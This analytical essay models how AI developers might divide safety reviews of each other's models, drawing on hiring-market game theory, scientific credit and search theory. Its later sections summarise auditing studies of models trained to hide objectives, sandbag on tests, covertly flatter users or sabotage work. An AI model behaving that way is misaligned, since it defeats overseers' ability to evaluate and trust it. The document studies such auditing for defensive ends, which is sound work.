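In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) return to the question of where firms get their advice and prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the candidates' values are spread. Each firm wants to hire one person and picks a source of advice, such as a shared algorithm or its own adviser. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The Price of Anarchy is at most 2, provided that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

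The proof compares an equilibrium with the best possible arrangement. If, at the equilibrium, earlier firms take candidates who make up at least half the value of the best arrangement, the equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is available when the firms' turns come, and they could get it by switching to the sources they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching at an equilibrium, they must already be getting at least that much.

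This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to interviews. Firms that take turns hiring can see who has already been hired, so they never use a slot on someone another firm is about to hire.

### Whether the firms would get there

Even if spreading out is in every firm's interest, the firms have to settle who interviews which applicants. The game has infinitely many equilibria, and a firm choosing at the same time as its competitors can't tell which one they expect. With two firms and *c* = 0.2, both might leave the top fifth to the other and interview everyone from 0.6 to 0.8. They would then hire 0.14 between them, less than the 0.18 from top-down selection.

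The two competitors could also keep switching indefinitely. If both start in the top fifth and each responds to the other's last choice, both move down to the second fifth. Both then see that the top fifth is empty and move back up.

Taking turns solves this. Suppose that *c* is 0.35, outcomes are correlated, and A chooses first. A interviews everyone above 0.65. B sees this, and its best response is to interview everyone from 0.433 to 0.65 alone and share everyone above 0.867 with A. These are the thresholds of the equal-utility equilibrium, so neither firm wants to change its choice. A hires 0.227 and B hires 0.180. Going first is an advantage, but B still hires more than the 0.144 that each firm gets under top-down selection.

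Baek and colleagues prove that one turn each is enough whenever capacities are small. With correlated outcomes and evenly spread scores, this means no firm can interview more than half the pool. With independent outcomes, the limit is much tighter and shrinks as firms are added. For four firms, it is about 2.5% of the pool each. The proof requires this limit, but the process can also work with larger capacities.

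Baek and colleagues also have a more general result for a version of the game in which firms choose among groups of applicants with similar scores. If firms change their choices one at a time, in any order, and each change benefits the firm making it, they eventually reach an equilibrium. This is because each change raises a single number, called a *potential*, by exactly as much as the moving firm gains. There are only finitely many ways to assign the groups, so the potential can't keep rising. With narrow enough groups, the result comes as close as desired to an equilibrium of the original game.

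Baek and colleagues extend the game to let firms pick applicants at random, by randomizing over a finite number of plans. They show that no equilibrium involves randomizing.

All of this requires each firm to know how many others are interviewing each applicant, which would be hard to work out from its own hiring record. The firms don't need to tell each other anything else, and nobody has to assign the applicants.

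### The same hires with fewer interviews

Spreading out could also let the firms do less work. Suppose *N* firms work top-down, using a capacity of *c* each. According to Baek and colleagues, they could hire just as many people at an equilibrium with a capacity of only *c*/*N* each, provided the total is small enough that they needn't interview anyone below 0.5.

When outcomes are correlated, two firms that each interview the same 200 people out of 1,000 together hire 180 of them. If they split the 200 instead, each firm needs only 100 interviews, and together they still hire 180.

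The paper also states the result for independent outcomes, but the proof assumes that interviewing each applicant once produces as many hires as interviewing each one *N* times, which is true only if outcomes are perfectly correlated. With independent outcomes, top-down selection in this example would hire about 197 people, because some applicants who fail with one firm pass with the other. Each firm would need about 111 interviews to match that if each applicant were interviewed only once, so the saving is about 45% rather than 50%.

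### When applicants prefer some firms

In the basic game, all firms are equally attractive. Baek and colleagues also consider a version with two tiers of firms, where applicants always prefer an offer from a tier A firm to one from a tier B firm.

When interview outcomes are correlated, a tier B firm gains nothing from interviewing anyone that tier A is interviewing, because an applicant who passes goes to tier A. So tier B firms interview only applicants below tier A's lowest threshold, and the tiers no longer overlap.

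In the case with *c* = 0.35, if applicants prefer A, it interviews everyone above 0.65 and B interviews everyone from 0.3 to 0.65. Together they hire 0.455, the same as under the planner and more than the 0.406 they hire when applicants are indifferent. But B hires only 0.166, less than either firm hires in the indifferent case.

Baek and colleagues state that tiers always increase the total when outcomes are correlated, but the increase can be zero. At *c* = 0.2, the total is 0.32 with or without tiers because the two firms had no overlap for the tiers to remove.

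When outcomes are independent, a tier B firm can still hire someone who failed at tier A, so the tiers overlap. In a simulation with ten tier A firms and five tier B firms, each able to interview 10% of the pool, the total was 0.61 with tiers and 0.55 without. With tiers, applicants with scores between 0.24 and 0.42 got more interviews, and those above 0.76 got fewer.

### The assumptions behind the results

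Baek and colleagues question several of their own assumptions, including that the game has a single round. A real firm that fails to fill its positions can go back and interview people it passed over, which would undo some of the damage from crowding. Baek and colleagues expect real hiring to fall somewhere between one round and a process that continues until nobody wants to switch.

They also count every hire equally, which they think is reasonable for a company filling many entry-level software jobs but much less so for one choosing an executive. A firm that valued its best hire far above the others would have more reason to compete for the top candidates.

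To use the payoff formulas, each firm has to know whether interview outcomes are correlated, independent or somewhere in between, and in practice it might not. It would still know that, of two applicants with the same number of competitors, the one with the higher score is the better choice. The firm also has to know how the score relates to the chance of passing. An algorithm may give only a ranking, or a number that doesn't match that chance, and then the firm needs experience to interpret it.

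Firms in the game choose applicants by score alone, while real firms also consider other information. Baek and colleagues argue that this difference matters less than it seems. Two real firms might both interview applicants who score 0.6, but from different colleges. Because scores in the game are continuous, tiny differences between them can represent such details, so the game already allows firms to divide up applicants who are practically tied.

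That argument covers details that help firms divide the applicants, but not private information about who is good. In the game, all firms have the same score for each applicant, so a firm learns nothing about quality from what its competitors do. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*, simulated a market where rankings are noisy and some candidates are busy with another firm. When the other firm also went after busy candidates, the most valuable candidate was free about a quarter of the time, and the least valuable ones were free about 90% of the time. Being busy was therefore a sign of quality, and a firm could do better by pursuing a busy candidate from further down the ranking. Donahue and colleagues see this as a possible motive for herding. A firm that knows where its competitors are looking might follow them instead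 of avoiding them.

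## Whether developers have a reason to avoid overlap

Firms that are hiring spread out across applicants because each applicant can accept only one job. Safety reviews have no such limit, so ten developers can review the same model and all learn that it is unsafe.

Whether developers would choose to review different models depends on how much a finding is worth to them and how much of that value remains when another developer makes the same finding. At least five answers are plausible, and they lead to different results even in a pool of two models.

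### Two developers and two models

Suppose two developers have one review slot each, and there are two models, one with a score of 0.9 and the other with a score of 0.6. Reviews are perfect for now (*q* = 1), so a second review of the same model never finds anything new. Expected detections are 0.9 if both developers review the 0.9 model and 1.5 if each reviews a different model.

Suppose a finding is worth 1 to a developer that makes it alone, and repeating the other developer's finding is worth a fraction *r* of that. If one developer is reviewing the model with a score of 0.9, the other can join it and expect 0.9*r*, or review the second model, with a score of 0.6, and expect 0.6. It avoids the overlap if *r* is less than 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. If the second model's score is 0.4 instead, *r* must be less than 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

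| What a developer gains | *r* | Detections with scores 0.9 and 0.6 | Detections with scores 0.9 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| An equal share of the credit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| A reward only for a sole finder | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| A benefit from every published finding | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| A share of the credit, and blame for skipping the top model | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

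The table is for the case where each developer knows what the other is doing and neither wants to change its choice. The blame in the last row counts as much as half a finding, which in effect raises *r* from 0.5 to 1.

### Private assurance

A developer that plans to run someone else's model wants to know whether it is safe. If developers keep their results private, a developer can find out only by reviewing the model, and a competitor's review of the same model does not reduce the value of its own. Both developers therefore review the 0.9 model, whatever they expect of each other, so top-down selection is the equilibrium and the Price of Naive Selection is 1.

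The loss grows with the number of developers. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, studied the same problem with players who each pick one site to search. When every visitor gets a site's full value, the loss can be a factor roughly equal to the number of players. Collet and Korman thought this rule was unlikely to occur in nature, presumably because animals that find the same food can't each eat all of it. But developers that find the same flaw can each make full use of the information.

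Private assurance doesn't always produce overlap, because developers depend on different models. Suppose one developer relies so heavily on the 0.6 model that a finding there is worth twice as much to it. Its expected value from reviewing that model is then 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so it leaves the 0.9 model to its competitor. If no developer plans to run a model, private assurance gives none of them a reason to review it, however high its score.

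### Shared credit

Finding a serious problem in a well-known model might also improve a developer's reputation. If *n* developers find the same problem and divide the credit equally, each expects *s*/*n*, the same as the payoff in hiring when interview outcomes are perfectly correlated. In the example, a developer that reviews the 0.9 model alongside its competitor expects 0.45, so it prefers the other model if that model's score is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4.

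The payoff is the same on average if the first developer to report a problem gets all the credit and everyone is equally likely to be first. This case therefore also covers bug bounties that pay only for the first report. If one developer is reliably faster, the slower one gains nothing by reviewing the same model and would rather review even the 0.4 model alone.

Philosophers of science used this payoff long before the hiring analysis. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess the structure and test their guesses by building models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so chemists who care only about finding the answer all choose it. If only guesswork would have succeeded, they never find the structure.

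In a neighboring country, the chemists want to win a prize. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning, so a chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Suppose crystallography has a 0.6 chance of success and guesswork 0.3, a few people are enough to give either method its full chance, and at most one method can work. Twelve prize-seekers then settle into eight using crystallography and four using guesswork. Each has a 0.075 chance of the prize, and anyone who switched methods would have a lower chance. The community's chance of finding the structure is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the high-minded chemists.

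Prize-seekers can still all stay with one method if the other needs many people before it produces anything. In one of Kitcher's formulas, with 100 chemists and methods that need 20 people to reach their full potential, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize when all 100 use crystallography. One who switched to guesswork would have about a 0.2% chance, so nobody switches. Three who switched together would each do slightly better than by staying. Kitcher concluded that lab directors who take their whole group with them when they switch can help. An AI developer is more like one of these directors than like a single chemist, since it can carry out an in-depth review by itself.

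### Choosing without knowing what the other will do

Kitcher's chemists can see how many people use each method, but two developers that choose secretly and at the same time can't see each other's choices. If the models score 0.9 and 0.6, the developers can split up in two ways. Each would rather review the 0.9 model, and nothing settles which of them gets it. Collet and Korman argue that players who can't coordinate are more likely to end up in a *symmetric equilibrium*, where all of them choose at random with the same probabilities.

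Suppose each developer picks the 0.9 model with probability *p*. Under shared credit, that model is worth 0.9 to a developer that reviews it alone and 0.45 to one that shares it, or 0.9 − 0.45*p* on average. The 0.6 model is worth 0.3 + 0.3*p* on average. A developer is willing to randomize only if these averages are equal, which gives *p* = 0.8.

Both developers then pick the 0.9 model 64% of the time and both pick the 0.6 model 4% of the time. They split up only 32% of the time. Expected detections are

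0.64 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 1.5 = 1.08.

If the developers agreed on which model each would review, they would get 1.5. Shared credit without coordination is only a little better than the 0.9 from top-down selection, so most of the possible gain depends on the developers learning each other's plans. Baek and colleagues prove that no equilibrium involves randomizing, but their proof is for a continuous pool of applicants and doesn't apply to a pool of two models.

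### How much shared credit can lose

Even when developers know each other's plans, shared credit can lead too many of them to review the highest-scoring models. Vetta (2002) proved that the Price of Anarchy, which measures this kind of loss, is at most 2 in any game that meets three conditions. First, an additional player must add less to the total when more players are already taking part. Second, each player must gain at least as much as its own participation adds to the total. Third, the players' combined gains must not exceed the total. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) sets out these conditions in order to apply the result to people who compete using generative AI.

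Shared credit meets all three conditions, but the loss can still come close to the limit. Suppose four developers have one slot each, one model has a score of 0.8, and several others have scores of 0.2. If all four review the 0.8 model, each expects credit for 0.2 detections and would gain nothing by switching to another model. Together they expect 0.8 detections, but they could expect 1.4 if three of them each reviewed a different 0.2 model, a ratio of 1.75. The same construction with *N* developers gives a ratio of 2 − 1/*N*.

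Private assurance violates the third condition. When both developers in the small example review the 0.9 model, their gains total 1.8, although expected detections are only 0.9. Vetta's limit therefore doesn't apply, and the loss can keep growing as developers join.

Unequal credit can also help. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) describes two ways to lead researchers who care about credit to the best mix of projects. The first is to give some projects more credit than their importance justifies. With scores of 0.9 and 0.4, a finding in the 0.4 model could earn a quarter more credit than usual. Reviewing that model alone would then be worth 0.5, more than the 0.45 from sharing the 0.9 model. The second is to give some researchers more credit than others for the same work. If a famous developer gets 60% of the credit for any joint finding, the other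 developer expects only 0.36 from sharing the 0.9 model and prefers the 0.4 model.

Collet and Korman object that setting the credit for each project requires knowing how many players there are, and that unequal credit for equal work may seem unfair. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) extended Kleinberg and Oren's game with a penalty for being scooped, or beaten to a result. For identical researchers, the penalty reduces the worst-case Price of Anarchy from 2 to below 1.5. Two developers choosing between models with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would review different ones if the penalty for being second exceeded a ninth of the credit for a finding. The embarrassment of being second may therefore help reduce overlap.

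### Rewards for a sole finder

A stricter rule would reward a developer only if nobody else found the same problem. Reviewing the same model as a competitor would then bring no reward, so two developers who knew each other's plans would review different models even if the second model's score were 0.1.

Collet and Korman prove that if players can't coordinate and must all use the same random strategy, no strategy produces higher expected coverage than the one they adopt at equilibrium under this rule. No other rule that depends only on the number of visitors achieves this for every set of values. Coverage is the total value of the sites visited, so with perfect reviews, expected coverage corresponds to expected detections.

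In the example, each developer now picks the 0.9 model with probability 0.6. Either choice then earns an expected reward of 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4 for that model and 0.6 × 0.6 for the other). Expected detections rise from 1.08 under shared credit to 1.14, while each developer's expected reward falls from 0.54 to 0.36.

The rule works because it rewards a review only when nobody else is reviewing the same model, which is the only time the review adds to the total. Each developer therefore gains as much as it contributes. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) notes that rewarding players with their marginal contribution always satisfies Vetta's conditions. Harsher penalties discourage overlap too much. If both developers lost half a finding's value whenever they found the same problem, they would avoid the 0.9 model too often, and expected detections would fall slightly,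 to about 1.133.

The best uncoordinated strategy falls well short of the 1.5 that the developers could get by agreeing. Collet and Korman show that the best such strategy always achieves more than 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the fully coordinated total. If *k* players each pick at random from the *k* best sites, the probability that they all miss a given site is (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, so even this simple strategy gets more than 63% of the total on average.

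The comparison changes when some developers can't review some models, for instance because a company gives only a few others access to its closed model. Suppose one developer can review either of two models, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and a second can review only the 0.9 model. If only a sole finder gets a reward, the first developer can take the 0.9 model, and the second gains nothing by reviewing it as well. The second developer's review slot then goes unused, and expected detections stay at 0.9. Under shared credit, the second developer would join for half the credit. The first would then expect 0.45 from staying and 0.8 from switching to the other model, so it would switch, and expected detections would be 1.7.

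*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a two-player example with restricted choices of this kind that reaches Vetta's limit of 2. No reward rule can remove the problem completely. According to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021), Gairing proved that in games where players try to cover as much as possible, the best rule guarantees only 1 − 1/*e* of the best total. This is the same 63%, but it applies even when the players know each other's choices.

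The *priority rule* in science is a milder version of the sole-finder rule. The first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and later ones get little or none. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule divides scientists among projects efficiently when a second success adds little to the first.

Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the first success is worth that much only if it is right, and that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking. In one large project, researchers repeated published psychology experiments and only about 39% of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers, and the papers that failed were cited about as often as those that passed. A reward for sole finders would cause the same problem in safety reviews. Developers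 would have no reason to check a competitor's reported finding, and a developer that confirmed one would take away the competitor's reward.

### When every developer benefits from every finding

If developers publish their results and trust each other's, a finding helps all of them, whoever makes it. When its competitor is reviewing the 0.9 model, a developer learns nothing more by reviewing it too, but it adds 0.6 expected detections by reviewing the 0.6 model. This is the same choice it faces under the sole-finder rule, so the equilibria are the same, including the one in which the developers choose at random and the expected number of detections is 1.14.

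If reviews are perfect and some model with a score above zero has no review, a developer could always gain by moving a duplicated review to that model. Reviews therefore would not overlap in any equilibrium where developers don't randomize. Developers also would not review a lower-scored model while a higher-scored one had no review, so 40 slots would go to the 40 highest-scored models, as they would under a central planner.

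Developers can have a reason to avoid overlap even if they only partly trust each other's reviews. Suppose two models score 0.9 and 0.6, and a developer values a competitor's finding at some fraction of its own. If the competitor is reviewing the 0.9 model, the developer gets 0.9 by repeating that review, or 0.6 plus the fraction of 0.9 by reviewing the other model. Reviewing the other model is better if the fraction is more than a third. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the fraction has to be more than five-ninths. A fraction of zero is the private assurance case, in which each developer values only its own findings.

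The drawback of sharing results is that developers could also benefit without reviewing anything. The example has so far assumed that review slots are free, but a developer has to pay specialists to keep them. Suppose a review costs 0.7 times the value of a finding. If results are private, both developers still review the 0.9 model. If results are public and trusted, neither reviews the 0.6 model, because each would pay 0.7 for a benefit of 0.6, even though the review would be worth 1.2 to the two developers together.

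The two developers may not even review the 0.9 model, because each would rather the other reviewed it. If they can't settle who does, each reviews it with probability 2/9 in the symmetric equilibrium. Neither reviews it about 60% of the time, and expected detections fall to 0.36. With four developers, nobody reviews it about 72% of the time. Publishing results could therefore lead to fewer detections than keeping them secret, unless the developers have already committed to a certain number of reviews.

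### Fear of blame

If a notorious model later causes harm, a developer that used it without reviewing it may have to explain why, which is harder if a competitor did review it. Suppose the models score 0.9 and 0.6, developers share credit, and a developer that skipped the 0.9 model also takes some blame if it turns out to be unsafe. Both developers then review the 0.9 model, instead of dividing the two models between them, once the loss from blame exceeds a sixth of a finding's value. Under the sole-finder rule, or if both benefit from every finding, the loss would have to exceed two-thirds of a finding's value.

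Managers can have a related motive. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. This can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) restate the argument in a comment on that paper. Two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has private evidence about whether the investment will pay off, but the evidence is informative only if the manager is able, and neither manager knows whether they are. Other people judge the managers' ability by what they decided and how the investment turned out.

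Suppose the investment had a 60% chance of success before anyone saw any evidence, and the two managers' evidence is equally reliable. The first manager invests, which reveals that their evidence was favorable. The second manager's evidence is unfavorable. The two cancel out, so the chance of success is still 60%. Investing is therefore more likely to look right, so the second manager invests too, and nobody else learns about the unfavorable evidence. If a failure would lose twice as much as a success would earn, the investment loses money on average, but the second manager still invests to protect their reputation.

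Scharfstein and Stein argued that such copying requires able managers to make similar mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this requirement holds only in a special case. In the example, that case would be a starting chance of exactly 50%. Copying should therefore be more common than the original analysis implied.

The danger of overlap is greatest when developers have private reasons to suspect different models. A developer that has seen a low-scored model behave oddly could add to coverage by reviewing it, but might decide not to after seeing its competitors review a famous one. Information about competitors' choices helps firms spread out in hiring, but developers who fear blame could use the same kind of information to copy each other.

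### Which case fits AI developers today

Nobody appears to have measured what a developer gains by reviewing another company's model, so developers' motives have to be inferred from how they behave. Private assurance seems most plausible as a motive for reviewing open-weight models, where overlap is most likely. A company that runs such a model can rarely rely on someone else's published result, since most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis examined had no safety disclosure. These developers would probably start with the highest-scored models they plan to use.

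Developers may also want credit, but a fairly small private benefit is enough to make them overlap again. Suppose two developers are choosing between models with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and part of a finding's value is private while the rest is credit they share. Both will review the 0.9 model if the private part is more than a third of the value.

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that developers benefit from every published finding, since OpenAI found Anthropic's tests useful. But it doesn't show whether either company skipped any work because of what the other had done.

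There is less evidence for the other cases. No public scheme appears to pay or rank developers for finding problems in each other's models, though publishing a finding probably brings some credit. A company that runs a notorious model might plausibly fear blame, but no developer seems to have said publicly that it chose a model to review for that reason. If a developer canceled a planned review after reading a competitor's results, that would be good evidence that trust is already high enough to prevent some overlap, but no such case appears to be public.

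## When a second review is worth more than a first review elsewhere

In the examples about incentives, every review of an unsafe model found its problem, so a repeated review added nothing. Real reviews miss problems, and if a review catches a serious one only 40% of the time, a high-scored model that has passed one review may still be more likely to be unsafe than most unreviewed models.

Moving a repeated review to a model that has none always raises coverage by one model, but it can lower expected detections if that model is much less likely to be unsafe.

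### What each further review adds

Suppose for now that reviewers' misses are independent. The *n*th review of a model finds something new only if the model is unsafe, the earlier *n* − 1 reviews all missed the problem, and this one catches it. The probability of that is

*s* × *q* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1).

A first review is worth *sq*, and each further review is worth 1 − *q* times as much as the one before. Together, the first *m* reviews are worth *s*(1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*), the formula from the first example.

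A second review of one model is worth as much as a first review of another model whose score is 1 − *q* times the first model's score. If a model scores 0.8, a second review of it is worth as much as a first review of a model that scores 0.48 when *q* is 0.4, or 0.08 when *q* is 0.9.

The total is the sum of these values across all reviews carried out. With a fixed number of slots, the best plan is to give each slot to the remaining review with the highest value. This plan never schedules a model's third review before its second, because each further review of the same model is worth less than the one before.

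### Three developers and six models

In one example, three developers have two review slots each, and six models, again called A to F, have scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Top-down selection gives A and B three reviews each, while full spreading gives every model one.

| *q* | Top-down | Full spreading | Best mix | Reviews of A to F in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
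| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.31 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

At *q* = 0.4, the six most valuable reviews are the first reviews of A (0.32), B (0.24), C (0.16) and D (0.12) and the second reviews of A (0.192) and B (0.144). Their values add up to 1.176. The developers could do all six if one reviewed A and B, another A and C, and the last B and D.

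For these scores, top-down selection beats full spreading when *q* is below about 0.52, but it is the best plan only when *q* is below about 0.18. Full spreading is best once *q* reaches 0.875. Between about 0.18 and 0.875, the developers should overlap on the top models and also review some others.

If all reviewers miss the same things, repeated reviews find nothing new, however low *q* is. In that case, at *q* = 0.4, top-down selection yields 0.56 expected detections, while full spreading still yields 0.96. So a low detection probability is a reason to repeat reviews only if the second reviewer has a real chance of catching what the first one missed.

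The detection probability also changes how much the developers' motives matter. Developers that care only about private assurance all review A and B. If misses are independent, their expected detections fall 35% short of the best possible total when *q* is 0.9, but only 7% short when *q* is 0.4. Developers that compete for credit and share it equally can settle on three reviews of A, two of B and one of C when *q* is 0.4, which yields 1.17 expected detections, almost the best possible. Competition for credit produces too much overlap when reviews are reliable, but some of that overlap is useful when they are unreliable.

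### The theory of search

The rule of taking the highest remaining value comes from work on searching for a hidden object. Searchers have used that theory to look for sunken ships and the flight recorders of a crashed airliner. *Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) considers a single target hidden in one of several regions. Each region has a probability *p* of containing the target, a probability *m* that one look misses the target if it is there, and a cost *c* per look. The goal is to choose the order of looks that gives the lowest expected cost of finding the target.

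Black's answer is to rank all possible looks by

*p*(1 − *m*)*m*^(*n* − 1)/*c*

and take them from the highest down. With equal costs and 1 − *q* in place of *m*, this is the value formula above.

The proof uses a graph of the probability of having found the target against the money spent. Each look adds a triangle with the look's cost as its base and the chance of finding the target on that look as its height. The expected cost of the search is the area above the resulting line. Every plan with a finite expected cost must keep returning to every region, so all such plans contain the same triangles in different orders. The area is smallest when the steepest triangles come first.

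Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, credits Bellman, Blackwell, Black and Kadane with independently finding rules of this kind, and gives conditions under which a similar rule is best when the chance of a miss is random. Lawrence Stone's 1975 textbook *Theory of Optimal Search* develops the theory at length.

According to Dobbie's *Search theory* (1963), Koopman and others noticed that searchers who make the best use of each new batch of effort end up with the same allocation as if they had planned it all at once. Developers who find money for more slots therefore don't need to redo their plan. With *q* = 0.4 and four extra slots, they would add, in order, a third review of A, a second of C, a third of B and, with the tenth slot overall, a first of E.

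Black's search stops when it finds its one target, whereas a pool can contain several unsafe models or none. The rule still gives developers the best plan they can fix in advance, because expected detections add up across models. But developers who review in rounds and share their results can do better. Suppose they have two review slots for models A and B, and *q* is 0.4. The best fixed plan reviews each model once, for 0.56 expected detections. If they review A first and find the problem, they should go on to B. If they find nothing, the chance that A is unsafe falls only from 0.8 to about 0.71, so a second review of A would add 0.28 expected detections, more than the 0.24 from a first review of B. Choosing the second review after seeing the first result raises expected detections from 0.56 to 0.59.

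This assumes that the developers know how likely each model is to be unsafe. According to Assaf and Zamir's *Optimal Sequential Search* (1985), the best strategy may be very different from the classical one when searchers are unsure of such probabilities and there are several objects to find.

### Severity, cost and false alarms

The developers can account for severity by multiplying each model's value by a weight for the damage its problem could do. If the problem suspected in D would do five times as much damage as any other, a first review of D at *q* = 0.4 is worth 0.6 instead of 0.12. The best plan becomes three reviews of D, two of A and one of B, even though D is fourth on the list.

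Differences in review time enter the rule as they do in Black's formula. Doubling the specialist time a review takes halves its value per hour. When reviews take different amounts of time and the total time available is small and fixed, the rule can fall slightly short of the best plan, because the next review on the list may not fit into the time left.

False alarms push reviews toward the top of the list. Suppose a review wrongly flags a safe model with probability 0.2, independently of other reviews, and flagging a safe model costs half as much as a finding is worth. The developers might delay a useful product, for example, or spend weeks looking for a problem that isn't there. At *q* = 0.4, a first review of F now has a value of

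0.1 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.05.

A first review of F does more harm than good, because F is probably safe. A first review of E is worth nothing. The best plan is now three reviews of A, two of B and one of C. If false alarms did no harm, it would be two reviews each of A and B and one each of C and D.

A second review can also check whether a flag is correct. The value formula leaves out this benefit because it counts only the first detection. In the same example, if one reviewer flags a model with A's score, the probability that it is unsafe is 0.89. For a model with E's score, that probability is only a third, and a second independent flag raises it to a half. Developers that spread their reviews down the list should therefore expect many of their flags on lower-ranked models to be wrong, and should keep some review slots for checking them.

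### How often auditors find planted problems

Measuring *q* requires models known to be unsafe. Researchers train a problem into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what the problem is to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a model that had a hidden objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found it. Four attempts at one problem are too few to estimate *q* precisely, because three successes are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

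Anthropic later gave the same model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internal workings. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

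Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of audits. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which uses another model to write a varied batch of text fragments for the tested model to continue.

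The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

These rates are generous in one respect, because the agent could make ten guesses after each audit and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any was right. In other respects, the test may understate what developers can do now. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, a real in-depth review would also involve people, and tools have improved. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes add-ons that train a model to report behaviors it has learned, and they outperformed every earlier method on the same 56 models.

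Two exercises with human auditors had very different results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do worse on tests than they could. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained two models that deliberately underperformed and three harmless ones with odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. In up to 160 person-hours, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the second underperformer but still classified only two of the five models correctly. The total allowance was 48 person-hours per model. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

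Anthropic's auditor did far better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit, and added two benign models. Petri, the automated testing tool, produced about 2,100 conversations. One researcher then had two hours to judge the five models using the results, and classified all of them correctly. However, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 0.3.

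No single *q* fits these results. The biggest difference between the exercises seems to be whether the model hides its problem, though they also differ in time, tools and auditors. Developers looking mainly for overt misbehavior could reasonably assume a high *q* and spread their reviews widely. For concealed problems, *q* may well be below a half, and repeated reviews of the most suspicious models become attractive if the reviewers don't all miss the same things.

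All these exercises used artificial problems. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may make a model easier to audit than one whose problem arose on its own. Real problems could therefore have a lower *q*.

### Whether auditors miss the same problems

A second review adds less than the formula predicts when some problems are harder to find than others. The ones that survive a first review are mostly the hard ones, and a similar reviewer will probably miss them again. If the detection probability averages *q* across problems and has variance *v*, a second review by the same method finds an extra share of unsafe models equal to

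*q*(1 − *q*) − *v*.

If every reviewer always finds some problems and never finds the others, *v* equals *q*(1 − *q*) and the second review adds nothing.

Two behaviors tested by Sheshadri and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Some models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and others agreed with users who were wrong. The agent audited each behavior 64 times with chat alone and 64 times with chat and summaries of conversations from Petri.

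| Tools | Protecting animals | Agreeing with users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | 60 of 64 | 17 of 64 | 60% |
| Chat and Petri summaries | 37 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 61% |

Suppose the two behaviors are equally common and repeated audits of the same behavior are independent. Two chat-only audits would find 73% of the problems, compared with 84% if both behaviors were equally hard to find. One audit with each method would find 85%. The second audit adds 13 percentage points if it repeats the first method and 25 if it uses the other, even though the two methods are about equally good on average.

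In the six-model example, that is enough to change the best plan. If every review uses chat alone, the developers should review A twice and B through E once. If second reviews use the other method, the developers should review A and B twice and C and D once, leaving out E and F. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two behaviors because the methods differed so much on them, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

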